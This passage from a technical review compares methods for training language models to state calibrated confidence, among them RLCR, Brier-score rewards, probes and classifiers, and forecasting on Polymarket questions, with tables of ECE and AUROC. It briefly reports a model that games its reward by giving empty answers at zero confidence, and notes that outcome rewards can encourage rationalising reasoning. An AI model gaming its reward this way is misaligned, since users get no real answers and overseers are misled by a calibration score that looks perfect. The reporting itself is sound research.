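In another experiment, the improvement came almost entirely from lowering the model's overall confidence. Damani and colleagues started from the RLVR model, which always stated about 100%, and trained it with the Brier reward alone. They applied the reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, leaving the answer untouched. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model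 would have scored by always stating 62%.

This training avoided the noise that a correctness reward adds to the confidence tokens, so that noise cannot explain why the model failed to learn which answers were wrong. Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLVR model's outputs may have had too little variety left, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. The first explanation fits the argument about rarely stated values. Running the same confidence-only training from the original model would help distinguish the two explanations, but they do not report such a run.

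They also tried training the whole response, including the answer, with the Brier reward alone. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy. In practice, RLCR therefore needs its correctness term when the reward also trains the answer.

### The reward and the reasoning about uncertainty

RLCR adds the Brier term and also has the model write an analysis of where its solution could be wrong. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues tested both trained models with and without the analysis.

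| Model and prompt | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar datasets | Average length in tokens, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, no analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

With the prompt held fixed, training with the Brier reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA by 0.28 to 0.31 and the analysis lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The analysis contributed a larger share on unfamiliar datasets, where it lowered ECE by 0.05 to 0.07 and the reward lowered it by 0.18 to 0.20.

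However, the RLCR model had written an analysis in every training response, and the researchers removed the analysis only at test time. Training with analyses may have helped the model even when it wrote none, so the experiment doesn't measure how well RLCR would work if the model never wrote one.

To examine what the analysis contributes, the researchers also trained separate networks to predict whether an answer was right, some from RLVR responses and some from RLCR responses that included the analysis but not the stated confidence. Networks with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted better from the responses with an analysis, but those with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either kind. The analysis seems to state explicitly information that a larger network can already extract from the solution.

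The quality of the analysis still matters for the confidence the model states. On mathematics, plain RLCR produced generic analyses, so the researchers added a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote critiques of 500 solutions without giving confidence values, and Qwen2.5-7B was trained to imitate them. RLCR from this starting point raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. As with CalibSFT, a different starting point improved the result under the same reward, although here the supervised stage didn't teach the model particular confidence values.

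### Comparison with separately trained classifiers

A classifier is a useful benchmark for stated confidence because it outputs its prediction directly and learns from exact gradients. Damani and colleagues trained two full copies of Qwen2.5-7B to judge the RLVR model's answers, one with logarithmic loss and one with the Brier score. They also trained a probe, a much simpler predictor that reads only the RLVR model's last layer, and used the average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training. Each cell below gives ECE followed by AUROC.

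| Method | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar, after HotpotQA | Mathematics | Unfamiliar, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0.60 |
| RLCR after supervised stage | – | – | 0.08 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.66 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.09 / 0.65 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.57 |
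| Probe | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.53 |
| Token probability | 0.36 / 0.72 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.52 | 0.43 / 0.52 |

On mathematics, plain RLCR had the same ECE as the classifiers but a much lower AUROC. The solutions evidently contained more signs of error than the model's stated confidence reflected. The classifiers judged a different model's solutions, but the two models were about equally accurate. The supervised stage closed the AUROC gap, so a model of this size can learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones as well as the classifiers did.

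Token probabilities had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, and ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR's confidences did. But they were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. A simple correction fitted on some labelled answers might have made them competitive on this dataset, though not on mathematics, where their AUROC was close to chance.

On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR beat both classifiers on both measures. It also needs only one model, while the classifiers need a second network of the same size.

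### Transfer to unfamiliar questions

After training on HotpotQA, the model's average ECE over six other datasets fell from 0.40 to 0.21. After training on mathematics, the average over five other datasets fell from 0.45 to 0.25. The results varied widely between datasets. The table gives those for the model trained on HotpotQA, in order of its accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC after |
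|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The model was well calibrated where accuracy was close to the level seen in training, and poorly calibrated at both extremes. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 12%, which leaves little room for underconfidence, so its calibration error there must be mostly overconfidence. Conversely, the error on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 91%, must be mostly underconfidence. If the errors are entirely in these directions, mean confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only about 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79 points.

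The model had therefore replaced its usual stated confidence, about 0.9 to 0.95, with a lower one that varied too little with difficulty. This made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA, because the old confidence happened to match an accuracy of 89%. Damani and colleagues explain the RLVR model's low ECE on this dataset the same way, calling the match a spurious correlation.

AUROC transferred better than the overall level of confidence did. It was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets, including CommonsenseQA, where ECE rose. A user could still have used the stated confidences on CommonsenseQA to find the answers most likely to be wrong, but would have needed a different threshold.

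On a SimpleQA question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, all three models named the wrong person. The untrained model stated 95% confidence, the RLVR model 100% and the RLCR model 25%. The RLCR model had noted in its analysis that the name it gave was not well known in the field. Its lower confidence is a large improvement, but its confidence in a made-up name should be much closer to zero.

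A model is also overconfident if it answers the same question several times and its confidences in the distinct answers add up to more than 1, because at most one of those answers can be right. Damani and colleagues averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 1. On the unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than the RLVR model's, so the RLCR model could still be confident in several incompatible answers.

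Random variation in the stated number explains little of this. When the researchers fixed an answer and had the model write its analysis repeatedly, its stated confidence usually varied little, and averaging the values improved the Brier score only modestly.

### The same training from other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other open models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the Brier score that each RLCR model would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

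| Starting model | ECE before | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, before and after RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.235 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.236 |

Qwen3-8B remained overconfident after RLCR. Its accuracy was 61.8%, so an ECE of 0.23 implies a mean confidence of about 0.85. Always stating a confidence of 0.62 would have given it a better Brier score, and so a higher reward, than it reached through training. This run is direct evidence that a proper reward does not guarantee calibration after training.

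OLMo's result is closer to a pure shift in overall confidence. It started with the highest ECE and ended at 0.09, but its Brier score was no better than it would get by always stating the same confidence, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

The two models did better on unfamiliar datasets than these figures suggest. Average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65 for OLMo and from 0.59 to 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, while ECE fell to 0.20 for OLMo and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. It is odd for a model to recognise its errors better on new kinds of questions than on the kind it trained on.

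Grading may be part of the reason. HotpotQA counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly. One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so a model that answers "French" gets no credit. Such failures depend on the wording of the reference, which a model can hardly predict. Most of the other datasets are graded by a language model or a mathematical checker, which should make the grades more predictable.

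### A rerun on harder mathematics

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran RLCR as a baseline for their own method in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and trained it on mathematics. RLCR had an average ECE of 0.189 over five mathematics sets and an accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 62.1% accuracy for GRPO with a correctness reward.

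They also report that on every dataset, all of RLCR's ECE came from bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, so its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLCR | Implied mean confidence | ECE, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 0.065 | 0.95 | 0.133 |
| AMC | 76.4% | 0.111 | 0.88 | 0.070 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8% | 0.205 | 0.77 | 0.068 |
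| AIME 2024 | 47.3% | 0.243 | 0.72 | 0.061 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 0.321 | 0.68 | 0.123 |

The pattern resembles the one on unfamiliar questions. The model lowered its confidence on harder problems, but by about half as much as it should have. From MATH-500 to AIME 2025, its accuracy fell by 53 points and its mean confidence by 27.

Outside mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.218 on programming problems, 0.404 on logic questions and 0.517 on GPQA. The GPQA figure is probably misleading. The model's accuracy there was 17.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many answers were missing or in the wrong format.

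Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), had an average ECE of 0.091 on mathematics. It works as follows.

1. The training program cuts a chain of reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately, four times at each point. The share of right answers estimates how likely the reasoning so far is to lead to a right answer.
2. A small probe reads the model's internal state at each point and learns to predict this share.
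3. The model's reward is its correctness plus a bonus. The bonus is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points.

RLCM's confidence therefore comes from the probe, not from a number the model writes. The comparison shows that a probe can be better calibrated than RLCR's stated confidence, but it doesn't show that the margin reward would improve stated confidence.

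The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that RLCR was worse calibrated than GRPO with no calibration reward. The GRPO model's ECE of 0.130 also came from a probe trained afterwards on labelled answers. Wang, Zuo and colleagues do not give the starting model's ECE for stated confidence, so RLCR's 0.189 could be a large improvement on it.

Their description of RLCR's confidence values is also hard to reconcile with these results. In a histogram in the appendix, most values are near zero, with a mean of 0.23 and a median of 0.01, but the benchmark results imply means between 0.58 and 0.95. The histogram may cover other questions or only part of the data, so it is weak evidence about why RLCR did badly. It does show few distinct values, as other work has found.

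In a further experiment, all the variants used a probe for confidence, and the language model's reward included a small Brier penalty on the probe's predictions. When the penalty applied only to the final answer, ECE was 0.200 on OlympiadBench, 0.224 on AIME 2024 and 0.317 on AIME 2025. With the penalty at the intermediate points instead, ECE fell to 0.100, 0.064 and 0.171, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Both versions used squared error, so the scoring rule cannot explain the difference. The intermediate version gave the model more targets per response, and each target was an average over four answers instead of a single verdict.

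The two papers also report different results on whether RLCR's confidence is useful for combining answers. With several attempts at a question, one can choose the most common answer or weight each vote by its stated confidence. In Damani and colleagues' tests, weighting by confidence improved on plain voting. In Wang, Zuo and colleagues' tests, it lowered RLCR's accuracy from 68.3% to 67.5% but raised RLCM's from 73.3% to 74.8%.

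### Forecasting real events

Unlike questions with known answers, questions about future events have outcomes that are uncertain even to a well-informed forecaster. The model's whole answer is a probability, so there is no separate correctness reward. Training can therefore use the Brier reward alone without any risk that the model will deliberately choose a bad answer.

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 generated ones, with news headlines from before each forecast. They tested it on 1,265 later questions. Two of the trained versions below don't divide by the group's standard deviation. One uses GRPO without that step. The other uses ReMax, which only subtracts a baseline, and combines seven forecasts per question.

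| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration improved, but the starting model was not badly calibrated. Its ECE of 0.089 is a sixth of Qwen2.5-7B's on HotpotQA, so this run does not test whether the Brier reward can repair severe overconfidence. There was also little room for improvement, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would by chance have an ECE of about 0.03 on this many questions. The 95% interval for the ReMax result runs from 0.041 to 0.082.

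Most of the improvement in the Brier score probably came from getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If the gap between confidence and frequency was about the same in every bin, the calibration part of the Brier score is roughly the square of ECE. On that assumption, the calibration part fell by about 0.005 for GRPO without division, out of a total improvement of 0.023. Calibration's share would be larger if the gaps were concentrated in a few bins. The market price was still much more accurate than any of the models.

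The researchers showed the model each training question only once. Repeated passes led to severe overfitting, because the model could learn what had happened instead of how to forecast it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% if training on outcomes continues for long enough, and suggests stopping early. The Brier reward does not prevent this, because a model that has memorised the outcome scores best by stating 0% or 100%.

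A single outcome is also a poor signal of how good the reasoning was. If an event with a 30% chance happens, the reward favours the response that gave it the highest probability. These errors average out over many events, but Xu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises it. They also recommend that training reports identify which actions receive credit, and whether more frequent rewards change calibration or only accuracy.

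Two later papers report opposite results. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses GRPO to train agents that search for evidence about future events, and rewards them with the negative Brier score once the outcomes are known. It reports that ECE fell gradually over successive days of training. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) accept that the Brier score can train calibrated forecasters in principle, but report that this kind of reinforcement learning degrades calibration in practice. The runs with and without division by the standard deviation had already shown that the same scoring rule can lead to either result.

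### Why the results differ

The starting model is the best-supported explanation for the differences. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, three models trained with the same reward on the same questions ended with ECEs from 0.03 to 0.23. The best result came from a base model, trained only to predict text. The worst came from Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively as an assistant and a reasoner. Wang, Luo and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B remained overconfident on a hard mathematics set. These results fit the idea that later training narrows the range of confidence values a model will state, but three models are too few to establish it, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, also an assistant, reached an ECE of 0.09.

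The amount of training also varied widely. One pass through HotpotQA with 32 responses per question gives about 640,000 responses. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained for 600 steps, with 32 questions per step and six responses per question, for a total of about 115,000 responses. Wang, Luo and colleagues used about 82,000 in their RLCR run. If a model rarely states low confidence, fewer responses per question and shorter training both make it less likely to learn to do so. RLCR might have done better in the later papers with more computation.

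Another difference is that Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, while Wang, Zuo and colleagues include it in their formula for GRPO and do not mention removing it for RLCR. If they kept it, their small groups of six would have worsened the distortion it causes on easy and hard questions.

The training questions may matter as much as the algorithm. Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs from HotpotQA, creating many questions that the model was likely to get wrong for a visible reason. A mistake in a long mathematical solution is harder to spot. RLCR's AUROC was no higher on mathematics than on HotpotQA, even though the classifiers' results suggest that more information was available on mathematics. The mathematics reruns by Ma and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues ended closer to the original mathematics result of 0.10 than to 0.03.

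All these RLCR runs used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A larger model might detect more of its errors, and some evidence suggests that larger models state a wider range of confidence values before training. Longer training as an assistant might also have given a larger model stronger habits. Dividing by the standard deviation also damaged calibration in the *AlphaBet* forecasting runs on GLM-4.5-Air, which suggests that at least this problem persists at a larger scale.
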